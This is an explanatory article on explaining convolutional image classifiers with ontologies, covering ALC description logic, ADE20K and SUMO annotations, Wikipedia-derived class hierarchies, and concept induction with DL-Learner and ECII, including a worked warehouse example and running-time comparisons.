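# Ontology-based explanations of convolutional networks using labelled and segmented images

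## What it means to explain a convolutional network with an ontology

A convolutional network is a kind of artificial neural network for images. It takes in the pixels of a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "kitchen", "street" or "highway". During training, an algorithm rather than a programmer sets the network's numerical weights, adjusting them until the scores match the labels on many example images. The resulting weights do not show in any readable form what the network has learned.

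An ontology is a machine-readable set of classes and relations, together with logical statements about them such as "every oak is a tree". Since 2017 researchers have used ontologies to describe what a trained network responds to. They show the network photographs whose contents people have already labelled, sort the photographs into two groups by how the network responds, and run a program that searches for a description that fits one group but not the other, such as "contains some building". Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017) outlined this method in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, and one of them, Pascal Hitzler, has worked on it since with collaborators at Wright State University and Kansas State University.

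The network has no access to the ontology, so a description can fit the piles perfectly and still name something the network does not use. For example, if every photograph with a building also shows a road, "contains some road" will fit as well as "contains some building".

### Layers, units and activations

The network processes a photograph in layers. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, and applies every filter to each local patch of the image. Each filter produces one feature map, or channel, which is a grid of numbers showing how strongly each place in the image matched the filter. The layer usually sets negative numbers to zero and may then merge neighbouring positions into one. The next layer applies its own filters to the stack of maps, so a number deep in the network depends on a larger area of the photograph than a number near the start.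 Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues write in *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks* that early layers tend to respond to edges and textures and later ones to pieces of objects. The network then flattens the last maps into a list of numbers and feeds it to dense layers, where each node computes a weighted sum of everything in the previous layer. The final dense layer gives the class scores.

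From here on, a unit is one channel of a convolutional layer or one node of a dense layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given image. Hidden units are those between the input and the final scores. Most papers use the word "neuron", but with different meanings. The tutorial defines a neuron as a single spatial position in a feature map, but the neurons it analyses are the 64 nodes of a dense layer. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, treat each channel as a neuron and average its feature map into one number.

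Averaging a unit's map discards the position of its responses. In a map of 7 by 7 places, a value of 4.9 at one place and zero at the other 48 averages to 0.1, and so does a value of 0.1 everywhere. The first pattern might be a sharp response to a wheel in the corner, and the second a response to nothing in particular. A method that works with averages can test only whether something appears in the photograph. To test whether the unit responded *at the wheel*, a researcher needs the full map and must know which pixels the wheel occupies.

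### Four things to record about a photograph of a street

Suppose the photograph shows a building, a parked car, a road and a strip of sky. A scene label is a single name for the whole image, such as "street", and is what a scene classifier learns to predict. An object tag indicates that a kind of object appears somewhere in the image, so this photograph might have the tags "building", "car", "road" and "sky", without their locations. A segmentation mask for the car is the set of pixels that belong to it. Many datasets instead provide a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the car that also includes some of the road. A part annotation marks out the wheel and records that it belongs to this car.

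Parts can have parts. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016), which describes a collection of annotated scenes that this research uses heavily, gives the example of a rim that is part of a wheel that is part of a car. It also separates objects with a definite shape, such as cars, from "stuff" such as sky and grass. A mask can mark either a whole class or a single object. If two cars are parked nose to tail, a class mask has one region marked "car", while instance masks keep the two cars apart. A single photograph can have all of these annotations. Datumaro's *ADE20k (v2020)*, the documentation of a dataset-conversion tool, describes a file layout in which one image file encodes object classes and instances in its colour channels, further files hold the parts at each level of the hierarchy, and a folder holds a separate mask for every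 object.

Masks depend on conventions. The ADE20K annotator outlined objects even where something else hides them, so the outlines overlap, and a program has to order the objects by depth. It puts backgrounds such as sky and wall at the back. If one outline lies wholly inside another, the inner object counts as nearer. If two outlines overlap only in part, the object with more of its outline's points in the shared region counts as nearer.

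Anyone who has the masks can derive the tags from them, but not the reverse. Outlining objects also takes far more labour than naming them. Sarker and colleagues used only the presence or absence of objects, and the tutorial leaves out masks and part relations to keep the logic manageable.

### The description logic ALC

To reason about tags, a program needs a language with exact meanings. Description logics are a family of such languages. Each is a fragment of first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". For the usual description logics, a program can always determine whether one statement follows from others. Description logics underlie the Web Ontology Language (OWL), the standard format for ontologies on the web. Sarker and colleagues need only a small description logic called ALC.

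ALC has three kinds of name: individuals, classes and roles. Individuals are single things, such as street1, the photograph, and car1, the car in it. Classes are sets of individuals, such as Car or Building. Roles are relations between two individuals, and for images the single role "contains" covers many of the relations needed. Since "class" can mean either a class in the ontology or a class that the network predicts, the text will specify which where the context leaves doubt. ALC builds class expressions from these names with five constructors.

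| Constructor | Example | In words |
|---|---|---|
| and | Vehicle ⊓ Damaged | things that are vehicles and are damaged |
| or | Oak ⊔ Maple | things that are oaks or maples |
| not | ¬Vehicle | everything that is not a vehicle |
| some | ∃contains.Building | things that contain at least one building |
| only | ∀contains.Vehicle | things that contain nothing except vehicles |

Expressions can be nested, and moving the brackets can change the meaning. ∃contains.(Vehicle ⊓ Damaged) describes photographs that contain a damaged vehicle. (∃contains.Vehicle) ⊓ (∃contains.Damaged) describes photographs that contain a vehicle and something damaged, so it includes a photograph of an intact car beside a broken fence. ALC cannot count, so "contains at least two cars" requires a more expressive logic.

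Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks (2012) warn in *A Description Logic Primer* that people often forget that a statement using "only" or "all" can be true when there is nothing for it to apply to. For example, "all of whose children are female" is true of everyone who has no children. Likewise, ∀contains.Vehicle, "contains only vehicles", is true of a photograph that contains nothing. The intended meaning is probably "contains at least one vehicle, and nothing except vehicles", which is written (∃contains.Vehicle) ⊓ (∀contains.Vehicle).

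Class expressions appear in two kinds of statement. General statements have the form C ⊑ D, meaning "every C is a D", as in Car ⊑ Vehicle. A set of them is a TBox (for "terminology"). Facts about individuals, such as Car(car1), "car1 is a car", and contains(street1, car1), "street1 contains car1", form an ABox (for "assertions"). A TBox and an ABox together form a knowledge base. Some papers, including that of Sarker and colleagues, use "ontology" for the whole knowledge base, but here it means the classes, relations and general statements without the facts.

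A knowledge base K entails a statement if the statement is true in every conceivable situation in which everything in K is true. The three statements just given entail that street1 contains a vehicle, written K ⊨ (∃contains.Vehicle)(street1), although no annotator used the word "vehicle". An explanation can therefore use more general words than the tags.

Entailment does not treat missing information as false, as a database query usually does. If nobody tagged a person in street1, K entails neither that the photograph contains a person nor that it contains none, since both situations are consistent with K. Logicians call this the open-world assumption, and it causes problems for descriptions with "not" and "only". For example, Sarker and colleagues obtained the description ∀contains.¬Floor, "contains nothing that is a floor", for a set of outdoor photographs. No list of tags entails this,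 because the annotator may have left out a floor. A program can accept the description only if it assumes that the recorded objects are the only ones present, so the quality of the explanation depends on how thorough the annotator was.

### Why background knowledge shortens an explanation

Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks long before they used ontologies, and the rules tended to be numerous and hard to read. The older work used propositional logic, in which a statement is either true or false and has no inner structure. To get these rules, researchers set an activation threshold and treated nodes above it as true and all others as false.

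Sarker and colleagues show what background knowledge adds with a very small example. Suppose the behaviour of a network comes down to two rules:

oak ∧ bench → park
maple ∧ bench → park

In words: given an oak and a bench the network answers "park", and given a maple and a bench it answers "park". (The paper suggests oak, maple and tree and leaves the other two letters without a meaning; "bench" and "park" are fillers.) Now add as background knowledge that every oak is a tree and every maple is a tree. One rule does the work of both:

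tree ∧ bench → park

With forty species in place of two, forty rules would shrink to one.

The example is adapted from *Propositional Rule Extraction from Neural Networks under Background Knowledge* by Labaf, Hitzler and Evans, which uses apples, bananas and fruit and also works out the conditions for shortening the rules. The shorter rules, combined with the background knowledge, must give exactly the same outputs as the original rules for every possible combination of inputs. Suppose "birch" is also an input and the background knowledge includes the fact that birches are trees. If the network does not output "park" for a birch and a bench, the rule about trees is false of this network and the two longer rules have to stay.

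Without background knowledge, and provided that switching an input on never switches an output off, Labaf and colleagues can rely on an earlier theorem that exactly one set of rules reproduces the network and contains nothing superfluous. With background knowledge, this uniqueness is no longer guaranteed, even when the merger is exact. They construct a case with a single rule that has n conditions, where the background knowledge offers two generalisations of each condition, much as "oak" could be generalised to "tree" or "source of timber". There are then at least 2ⁿ equally exact rule sets, which for ten conditions means at least 1,024. They all describe the same network behaviour and differ only in vocabulary, so that behaviour gives no reason to prefer one over another.

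Labaf and colleagues present these theorems as groundwork. The theorems do not carry over directly to image classifiers, which in general break the condition about switching inputs on. But the same shortening is possible in ALC. Given Oak ⊑ Tree and Maple ⊑ Tree, a search program can offer ∃contains.Tree, "contains some tree", instead of ∃contains.(Oak ⊔ Maple). If no photograph in the collection shows another kind of tree, such as a birch, both descriptions match the same photographs, and a program that prefers short descriptions will pick the broader one.

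### Explaining a choice of class, and explaining a unit

Researchers can use the same method to answer two questions about a network. The first is why the network puts certain images in a class. For the class "street", the positive examples, which the description should cover, are photographs the network classifies as "street", and the negative examples are photographs it classifies as something else. Sarker and colleagues addressed only this question and left hidden units for later work.

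The other question is what makes a given hidden unit respond. To answer it, the researcher sorts images by how strongly they activate the unit. In the tutorial by Dalal and colleagues, an image is a positive example if it produces at least 80% of the unit's highest activation on any image, and a negative example if it produces at most 20% of that maximum. Images in between are excluded. If a unit responds to cars, trucks and motorcycles but not to bicycles or pedestrians, the search may return "motor vehicle".

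Answering one question does not answer the other. A description of the outputs ignores how the network produces them, so two networks with quite different internals could have the same description. A description of a unit does concern the internals, but a unit can respond reliably to crosswalks and still have almost no effect on the score for "street". In their agricultural study, Dalal and colleagues partly connect the two by analysing only units whose activation correlates with the network's confidence in its prediction. However, this correlation is weaker than evidence that the prediction depends on the unit.

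The same steps apply to either question. People annotate a set of photographs, and a program translates the annotations into facts such as contains(street1, car1) and attaches them to the ontology's class hierarchy. The researcher runs the trained network on the photographs and sorts them, by predicted class or by activation, into positive examples P and negative examples N. A search program then looks for a class expression E such that K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P and for no member of N, or, if it finds none, for the expression with the fewest errors. The description is still a guess at this point, because the network's output has been used only to sort the photographs, and all the terms come from the annotators and the ontology. The researcher then tests the description on images that were not used in the search. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*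 (2026), for instance, takes them from a web image search for the proposed label and measures how many of them activate the unit.

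## How annotated images become facts in an ontology

The photographs in most of these experiments come from ADE20K. Zhou and colleagues wanted every pixel in the dataset to have a name, without restricting the names to a fixed list. They reported 20,210 training images, 2,000 validation images and 3,000 test images. The training set has since grown to 25,574 images, according to the dataset's page at MIT CSAIL, which distributes it.

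### What ADE20K records about each photograph

A single expert annotated the photographs, using a drawing tool called LabelMe to trace a polygon around each object and name it. In many cases the expert also outlined the object's parts. Each object has notes on whether it is partly hidden and whether the edge of the photograph cuts it off. There was no starting list of names, so the expert kept a dictionary and added each new kind of object to it. The dictionary reached 3,169 names, of which 2,693 are for objects and background "stuff" and 476 are for parts. It was still gaining about one new kind of object for every 300 outlines.

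An average image has 19.5 objects of 10.5 kinds. About three quarters of the objects have parts, with three parts each on average, although only the validation images have complete part annotations.

To see how stable the annotations were, Zhou and colleagues asked the annotator to redo 61 images after six months. The two versions agreed on 82.4% of pixels. Differences in how precisely the annotator traced outlines account for 5.7% of pixels and would not change an object tag. Differences in naming account for another 6.0%, as when the same large vehicle is a "car" in one version and a "truck" in the other. These were concentrated in a few images, and the median image had only 0.3%. Objects that appear in only one version make up the remaining 5.9%. Percentages of pixels do not translate directly into percentages of tags, because overlooking a small clock changes very few pixels but removes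 a tag from the image.

Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts a copy of the dataset. The record for a wall in a photograph of a church apse gives the wall's name, its rank in depth, notes on whether it is hidden or cropped, and any larger object it is part of. The record also lists increasingly general names for the wall, from "wall" through "partition, divider" and "structure, construction" up to "entity".

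The ontology studies keep almost none of this. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) and *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) use only object tags, as the 2017 study did. A footnote in the 2024 paper gives a practical reason. DL-Learner, the program used to search for descriptions in 2017, can handle complex annotations written as OWL statements, but it is too slow for background knowledge as large as that in these studies, so they use a faster program called ECII with simple tags.

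### Six warehouse photographs in SUMO

In their 2017 study, Sarker and colleagues used six ADE20K photographs, three of outdoor warehouses (p1 to p3, the positive examples) and three of indoor warehouses (n1 to n3, the negative examples). They treated the dataset's scene labels as the output of a trained network, without running one.

For the background knowledge they chose the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, or SUMO, a general-purpose ontology whose developers began work in 2000, as Pease and Benzmueller, in *Ontology Archaeology*, recount. An "upper" ontology starts from very general classes, such as Object, which more specialised ontologies can then extend. Sarker and colleagues kept only the objects that they could easily relate to SUMO:

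| Image | Scene | Objects kept |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | outdoor | road, window, door, wheel, sidewalk, truck, box, building |
| p2 | outdoor | tree, road, window, timber, building, lumber |
| p3 | outdoor | hand, sidewalk, clock, steps, door, face, building, window, road |
| n1 | indoor | shelf, ceiling, floor |
| n2 | indoor | box, floor, wall, ceiling, product |
| n3 | indoor | ceiling, wall, shelf, floor, product |

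For each word in the lists, they looked for a SUMO class with that meaning. If they found none, they created a class and inserted it by hand at a suitable place in the hierarchy. They then made each photograph an individual, made another individual for each object listed for it, and stated which class each object belongs to. Finally they connected the photograph to its objects with the single role "contains". For p1 this gives eight facts about what the objects are:

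Road(road1), Window(window1), Door(door1), Wheel(wheel1), Sidewalk(sidewalk1), Truck(truck1), Box(box1), Building(building1)

and eight about where they are:

contains(p1, road1), contains(p1, window1), contains(p1, door1), contains(p1, wheel1), contains(p1, sidewalk1), contains(p1, truck1), contains(p1, box1), contains(p1, building1)

The road in p2 is a different individual, road2. If the two photographs shared one road, any further statement about it, such as that it is wet, would apply to both photographs. The six lists have 36 entries, so the whole example has 72 facts.

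These facts leave out much of the photograph. The building in p1 may have a dozen windows, but the knowledge base has only window1. It also has a truck and a wheel but no statement that the wheel belongs to the truck, so it does not entail that p1 contains a truck with a wheel.

SUMO adds more general vocabulary to the facts. It places roads under SelfConnectedObject, its class for objects that are all in one piece, so the knowledge base entails that p1 contains a self-connected object. One of the ten descriptions that DL-Learner returned for the outdoor photographs uses this class.

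A person who places words in the ontology by hand can also consider what they mean. The list for p3 has a hand, a face and a clock but no person, so the hand and the face probably belong to the clock. A program that matched words only by spelling could easily classify them as human body parts.

### Turning Wikipedia's categories into a class hierarchy

Placing words by hand is feasible for six photographs but not for thousands of object names. Sarker, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Wikipedia Knowledge Graph for Explainable AI* (2020), built a far larger hierarchy from the English Wikipedia, whose editors sort articles into categories and categories into broader categories. They turned every category into a class and every subcategory link into a subclass statement. Each article became an individual that belongs to the classes made from its categories. Albert Einstein, whose article had 148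 categories in January 2020, thus belongs to American inventors among other classes. Since that category lies within Inventors by nationality, the ontology also has the statement

American_inventors ⊑ Inventors_by_nationality

Collecting the links by visiting Wikipedia page by page took about five days, while reading them from its downloadable database took an hour.

Wikipedia's categories contain loops, so the result was not yet a hierarchy. For example, "1949 establishments in Asia" was listed both above and below "1949 establishments in India". If both links are read as subclass statements, the two classes must have exactly the same members. Loops also make it unclear which class a program should treat as more general.

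Sarker and colleagues removed the loops with a breadth-first search. Their program starts at Wikipedia's top category, "Main topic classifications", and records subcategories level by level. It drops any link that leads back to a category higher up on the same path. If it reaches the Asian category before the Indian one, it keeps the statement that every 1949 establishment in India is a 1949 establishment in Asia, and drops the reverse. That would be the right choice, but only because the program happened to visit the categories in that order.

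By the paper's counts, this step removed about 2% of the classes, 33% of the subclass statements and 51% of the statements that put articles into classes. (The paper prints the first and last figures as 0.02% and 0.5%, apparently fractions with a percent sign added.) The articles matter little for photographs, but a program needs the subclass statements to generalise from a tag.

Sarker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that little information was lost. They found 22 class names spelled identically in the Wikipedia hierarchy, SUMO and DBpedia, a third public source of structured knowledge, and compared the classes directly above them. They discuss the five that begin with B, such as Beer and Building, and report broadly similar parents in all three sources. This is reassuring about common words, but 22 classes are too few to show the effect of losing nearly two million subclass statements.

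### Matching tags to classes by spelling

To attach photographs to this hierarchy, Dalal and colleagues (2023) compare each object name with the class names by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one word into the other. They accept only a distance of 0, which means identical spelling. For one ADE20K photograph tagged "door", the program links the tag to the class "door". ECII's function for combining ontologies does this automatically. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* first builds a small ontology for each image and then uses ECII to merge them all with the Wikipedia hierarchy. The 2023 study does not use the scene label for matching, so a photograph of a street is connected to the hierarchy only through the objects in it.

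Requiring identical spelling prevents some absurd matches, such as "car" with "cat", which differ by only one letter. But it also separates words that belong together, such as "car" and "cars", which are also one letter apart, and "closet" and "wardrobe", which share few letters. Suppose a unit responds to large bedroom cupboards, and half of the photographs that activate it are tagged "closet" and the other half "wardrobe". Each class then fits only half of the positive examples. Unless the hierarchy has a suitable class above both, the search program has to join the two with "or" or describe something else in the room.

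Some of the published labels show this separation. In the 2023 study, one unit is labelled "building" and another "edifice, skyscraper", although an edifice is a building. A lower-ranked suggestion for a third unit is "bushes, bush", which as a class expression matches photographs that contain both bushes and a bush. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) lists "wardrobe and air_conditioning" and "closet and air_conditioning" as separate labels with separate error rates.

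The 2026 case study uses a different set of photographs, SUN2012, which comes from the SUN database. Zhou and colleagues describe that database's object labels as noisy. Two units in the case study received the label "cars" and one received the misspelled label "brocoli, cheese". Wikipedia is unlikely to have a category with that spelling, so the merged ontology probably keeps a tag as its own class even if it matches nothing in the hierarchy. Such a class would have no more general classes above it, and a tag of "brocoli" would therefore not count as a vegetable.

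Words with the same spelling can also have different meanings, as the 22 shared class names show. "Sound" is a body of water in SUMO and a kind of document or work in DBpedia, while Wikipedia places it under consciousness and mind. "Painting" is an artwork in DBpedia, but in SUMO it is a way of colouring or covering something. A program that matched tags to SUMO by spelling would therefore record a painting on a bedroom wall as an act of colouring. In the SUN2012 study, one unit has the label "shell", which could mean a seashell, an eggshell or a piece of ammunition. The researchers then test the label by searching the web for "shell", which does not resolve the ambiguity.

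ADE20K and SUMO may already offer a better way to match tags to classes than comparing spellings. According to its website, SUMO has mappings to all of WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The chains of general names in the ADE20K records look like WordNet's. If they are, a program could use them to find the meaning the annotator had in mind for a tag, and then the SUMO class for that meaning.

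### SUMO and the Wikipedia hierarchy compared

The counts below come from the 2020 paper by Sarker and colleagues. In 2017 they put SUMO at about 25,000 terms, so its reported size depends on what one counts.

| | SUMO | Wikipedia hierarchy, loops removed |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 4,558 | 1,860,342 |
| Individuals | 86,475 | 6,079,748 |
| Subclass statements | 5,330 | 3,973,845 |
| Statements placing individuals in classes | 167,381 | 27,991,282 |
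| Classes directly above Building | StationaryArtifact | Construction, Engineering, Society and others |

The Wikipedia hierarchy has about 400 times as many classes, but it contains only claims that one class lies within another or that an individual belongs to a class. Subtracting these claims from the paper's total of 39,905,216 axioms leaves the number of classes and individuals combined, to within one, so the remaining axioms almost certainly just list the names in use.

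SUMO can express more complicated claims, for instance that every country has a capital. Its developers write it in SUO-KIF, a language that covers first-order logic and some extensions. OWL cannot express all of that, so a program that reads OWL, such as DL-Learner, can use only part of SUMO.

Richer statements also make mistakes easier to find. The developers of Adimen-SUMO translated 88% of SUMO into standard first-order logic and checked it with theorem provers, programs that work out what follows from a set of statements. They found and repaired problems including incorrectly defined axioms and redundancies.

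A theorem prover would be of little use for finding false claims in the Wikipedia hierarchy. To derive a contradiction, it needs a statement that rules something out, such as "no building is a society", and the hierarchy has no such statements. The hierarchy does include Building ⊑ Society, so if the warehouse facts were attached to it, they would entail that p1 contains a society, and no logical check would detect the error.

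Such statements arise because Wikipedia's editors use categories to help readers find related articles. Sarker and colleagues point out that the category "German inventors" lies within "Science and technology in Germany". If this is treated as a subclass statement, it means that every German inventor is a science or a technology. Sarker and colleagues also note that anyone can edit Wikipedia's categories, whereas experts curate SUMO by hand.

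Even an ontology curated by experts can produce surprises. SUMO does not class a shelf as furniture, which affected the description that DL-Learner found for a set of warehouse photographs in the 2017 study. But in a hierarchy the size of SUMO's, a researcher can find and correct the cause. In the 2023 study, Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their background knowledge and mappings are "not tightly curated", because they had to rely on heuristics at the scale they worked at. They expect more careful quality control to improve their results.

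## How concept induction finds an explanation

Once the annotations are in the knowledge base, finding a description is a problem in logic, and the network plays no further part in it. Given the knowledge base K, the positive examples P and the negative examples N, the program looks for a class expression E such that

K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P, and
K ⊭ E(n) for every n in N.

Researchers call this search concept induction or concept learning, and say that E covers an example if K entails that E is true of it. The condition on N requires only that E cover no negative example, which is weaker than requiring K to entail that E is false of each one.

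Sometimes no expression meets both conditions. If two photographs have exactly the same tags and one is in P and the other in N, every expression built from the tags matches both or neither. According to *Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning* (2025), most programs of this kind therefore maximise a quality function, which scores each expression between 0 and 1.

A problem can also have far too many solutions. For the three outdoor warehouses, a program could list everything in the first photograph, then "or", then everything in the second, and so on. The result would meet both conditions but probably fail on a fourth warehouse. This is one reason the programs favour short expressions.

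### DL-Learner searches from the general to the specific

Lehmann and Hitzler (2009), in *Concept learning in description logics using refinement operators*, describe the search that they built into DL-Learner. It starts from the most general class, written ⊤, which contains everything, and makes the expression more specific one step at a time. A refinement operator proposes the steps. This is a function that takes an expression and returns a set of expressions that are at least as specific. Theirs can:

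- replace ⊤ with a simple expression such as "contains something", or with several joined by "or"
- replace a class with one directly below it in the hierarchy, such as Vehicle with Car
- replace a negated class with the negation of the class directly above it, such as ¬Car with ¬Vehicle
- make the same kinds of change inside "some" and "only", or replace a role with a narrower one
- add a further condition with "and".

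DL-Learner searches from general expressions to more specific ones, which lets it skip whole branches of the search. If "contains some door" misses a photograph, "contains some wooden door" must miss it too. The user sets an error limit, and DL-Learner never refines an expression that misses more positive examples than the limit allows.

To choose which of the remaining expressions to refine next, DL-Learner gives each one a score. The main ingredient is coverage, which Lehmann and Hitzler call accuracy:

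coverage(E) = 1 − (u + c) / (|P| + |N|)

Here u is the number of positive examples that E misses and c is the number of negative examples that it covers. With the default settings, the score is

coverage + 0.5 × (gain in coverage over the parent expression) − 0.02 × n

where n is the length up to which the program has already refined the expression. Length is a count of names and logical symbols, so ∃contains.Building has length 3. The program takes the expression with the highest score, generates its refinements of length n + 1, scores them and raises n by one. Each visit thus costs the expression 0.02 points, and eventually another branch gets its turn.

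Lehmann and Hitzler illustrate this with Michalski's trains, a standard puzzle where the task is to tell positive trains from negative ones by their cars. The search first tries ⊤ and Train, which cover every example. It then reaches ∃hasCar.⊤, "has some car", and from there ∃hasCar.Closed, which covers all the positive trains and two of the negative ones. At length 5, it finds ∃hasCar.(Closed ⊓ Short), "has a car that is closed and short", which separates the two groups.

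Ideally, a refinement operator could reach every more specific meaning, would return only finitely many refinements at a time, and would change the meaning at each step. Lehmann and Hitzler prove that no operator for ALC has all three properties. They give up finiteness, since the limit on length keeps each batch of refinements finite anyway. Their operator can reach the same expression by several routes, so the program checks for duplicates, which typically takes about 1% of the running time.

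They also prove that if ALC contains a solution, the search will end with a correct one. The proof does not guarantee that the search will be quick or that the solution will fit new examples. *SAT-Based PAC Learning of Description Logic Concepts* (2023) compares two closely related refinement operators for a simpler logic. A learning program based on one of them needs only a modest number of examples to find, with high probability, an expression that is nearly right for new cases, but a program based on the other lacks this property. Programs in actual use have more complicated operators and many shortcuts, so it is difficult to establish whether they have it. A description that sorts P and N perfectly therefore still needs testing on other photographs.

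The preference for short expressions at least produces readable results. On a benchmark about moral reasoning, DL-Learner's expressions had 8 symbols and classified 97.8% of held-out examples correctly. Expressions from another program, YinYang, averaged 69 symbols and classified 50% correctly.

### Ten descriptions of three outdoor warehouses

The warehouse facts are few enough to check by hand. The outdoor photographs p1 to p3 are the positive examples, and the indoor photographs n1 to n3 are the negative ones.

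| Expression | Positives covered | Negatives covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∃contains.⊤ | p1, p2, p3 | n1, n2, n3 | 3/6 |
| ∃contains.Box | p1 | n2 | 3/6 |
| ∃contains.Tree | p2 | none | 4/6 |
| ∃contains.Door | p1, p3 | none | 5/6 |
| ∃contains.Building | p1, p2, p3 | none | 6/6 |

"Contains some door" fails only on p2, which has no door in its list. If the user tolerates no errors, DL-Learner drops it at this point. "Contains some building" sorts all six photographs correctly and is one of the ten solutions that Sarker and colleagues report, in this order:

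| Solution | In words | Listed object responsible |
|---|---|---|
| ∃contains.Window | contains some window | window |
| ∃contains.Transitway | contains some transitway | road |
| ∃contains.SelfConnectedObject | contains some object that is all in one piece | road |
| ∃contains.Roadway | contains some roadway | road |
| ∃contains.Road | contains some road | road |
| ∃contains.LandTransitway | contains some transitway on land | road |
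| ∃contains.LandArea | contains some area of land | road |
| ∃contains.Building | contains some building | building |
| ∀contains.¬Floor | contains nothing that is a floor | floor |
| ∀contains.¬Ceiling | contains nothing that is a ceiling | ceiling |

The number ten may come from a setting, since DL-Learner's option list gives ten as the default maximum number of results for CELOE, its ontology engineering algorithm.

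The third column is partly inferred. Sarker and colleagues explain that Road lies below SelfConnectedObject in SUMO. For the other general classes, the inference comes from p2, whose list has only a tree, a road, a window, timber, a building and lumber. The road is the only plausible transitway or area of land among them. The ten descriptions therefore rest on five kinds of object: road, window and building, which are in every outdoor list, and floor and ceiling, which are in every indoor list. Nothing in the six photographs favours one of these over another.

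Sarker and colleagues find the solutions that use only SUMO's vocabulary more interesting than those that repeat the annotator's words. Nobody used "transitway" as a tag, but a person might well find it a useful summary if some photographs showed roads and others railways. Here every photograph in P shows a road, so the broader word adds only an untested claim about railways.

The description with SelfConnectedObject can exclude the indoor photographs only if none of their listed objects belongs to that class, although in everyday terms a box or a shelf is also in one piece. It works because the knowledge base does not place the indoor objects under SelfConnectedObject, and the search treats the missing classification as enough to exclude the photographs. The same treatment of missing information lets "contains some building" exclude three photographs that were presumably taken inside buildings.

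### Objects that nobody listed

A missing fact is therefore enough to meet the condition for a negative example. For a positive example, K has to entail the description, which is a problem for ∀contains.¬Floor.

Standard ontology reasoning makes the open-world assumption, so p1 may contain a floor that the annotator left off its list of eight objects. Even if the list were complete, K would still have to entail that none of the eight is a floor. For example, the statement that road1 is a road does not rule out that it is also a floor unless the ontology states that no road is a floor. Under the standard reading, ∀contains.¬Floor therefore covers none of the six photographs. It correctly excludes all three negatives but misses all three positives, so its coverage is 0.5, the same as that of ⊤.

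Under the closed-world reading, anything the knowledge base does not contain or entail is false. p1 then contains only the eight objects, none of which is a floor. The description now covers the three outdoor photographs and none of the indoor ones, so its coverage rises to 1.

DL-Learner can use either a standard OWL reasoner or its own approximate one (Lehmann, 2009). The built-in reasoner first uses Pellet, a standard reasoner, to work out the class memberships. It then keeps them in memory and answers all later queries from them, under what Lehmann calls a "local closed world assumption".

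Lehmann and Hitzler give two reasons for this option. Under the open-world assumption, a program can hardly ever learn a description such as "has only male children", because a person's recorded children may not be all of them. The built-in reasoner is also much faster, cutting the average learning time on a problem about poker hands from 19.7 to 1.5 seconds. Among their benchmarks, dropping the open-world assumption changed test accuracy only on that problem, lowering it from 100% to 96.2%.

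Sarker and colleagues do not name the reasoner they used for the warehouses. They almost certainly used the closed-world option, since two of their ten solutions use "only". The alternative would have been to add statements that close each list, and they do not describe adding any.

### ECII calls the reasoner once

When DL-Learner uses a standard reasoner, it has to call the reasoner every time it tests an expression. These calls take up most of the running time, and they take longer on larger ontologies. On ADE20K photographs, a single run could easily take more than two hours, and explaining a network may require thousands of runs. *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (Sarker and Hitzler, 2018) therefore introduced ECII, short for "Efficient Concept Induction from Instances". ECII calls a reasoner only once per run but gives up the guarantee of finding a solution.

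The single call produces a list of members for every named class. For the warehouses, the three roads appear on the lists for Road and every class above it, including Roadway and Transitway. To test "contains some transitway", ECII finds the photographs that contain something on the Transitway list and compares them with P and N. ECII handles "and" by keeping what two lists share, "or" by merging them, and "not" by taking everything that isn't on a list.

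ECII does not refine expressions either. With its default settings, it assembles them in three stages:

1. It forms clauses that consist of a class with possible exceptions, such as Vehicle ⊓ ¬(Truck ⊔ Bus), using at most three classes, and keeps the best 50.
2. It joins up to three of these clauses with "or" and again keeps the best 50.
3. It puts "contains some" in front and adds a class for the photograph itself.

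The outcome might be ∃contains.((Vehicle ⊓ ¬(Truck ⊔ Bus)) ⊔ Building), "contains a building, or a vehicle other than a truck or a bus".

ECII never builds expressions with "only", so it could return at most eight of the ten warehouse solutions. It cannot express "contains no floor" or "contains no ceiling". The closest it can get to the first is "contains something that is not a floor", which is true of all six photographs on the closed-world reading. ECII uses this reading for exceptions, counting every object that is not on the list for Truck as something other than a truck.

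ECII also does not handle relations between objects. It takes only facts about which objects a photograph contains and which classes they belong to. Even if someone added ADE20K's part annotations to the knowledge base, ECII could not find "contains a truck that has a wheel" unless they first rewrote those annotations in this simpler form.

ECII can also discard a good description in its first stage, where it counts objects instead of photographs. The outdoor lists have 23 objects and the indoor lists 13. The class Building correctly picks out 3 of the 23 and leaves out all 13, so it scores 16/36, or 0.44. A class that includes everything scores 23/36, or 0.64, although "contains something" sorts only half the photographs correctly. Building would easily stay among the best 50 clauses in this example, but with a large ontology, ECII could discard a class that fits only one object in each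 photograph before it counts photographs.

By default, ECII deletes every class that occurs among both the positive and the negative examples, to avoid overly broad classes. This is drastic, since it also deletes a class found in every positive photograph and only one negative one. The user can switch the deletion off, but ECII then takes longer to run.

### Running times

Sarker and Hitzler compared the two programs on five small benchmarks and on four knowledge bases made from ADE20K and SUMO. DL-Learner was faster on four of the five small ones. The results for ADE20K were quite different:

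| Logical statements | DL-Learner, seconds | ECII, seconds | DL-Learner, coverage | ECII, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,714 | 577 | 2 | 0.926 | 0.416 |
| 7,300 | 983 | 21 | 1.000 | 0.673 |
| 12,193 | 4,500 (time limit) | 51 | 0.375 | 0.937 |
| 47,468 | 4,500 (time limit) | 116 | 0.375 | not computed |

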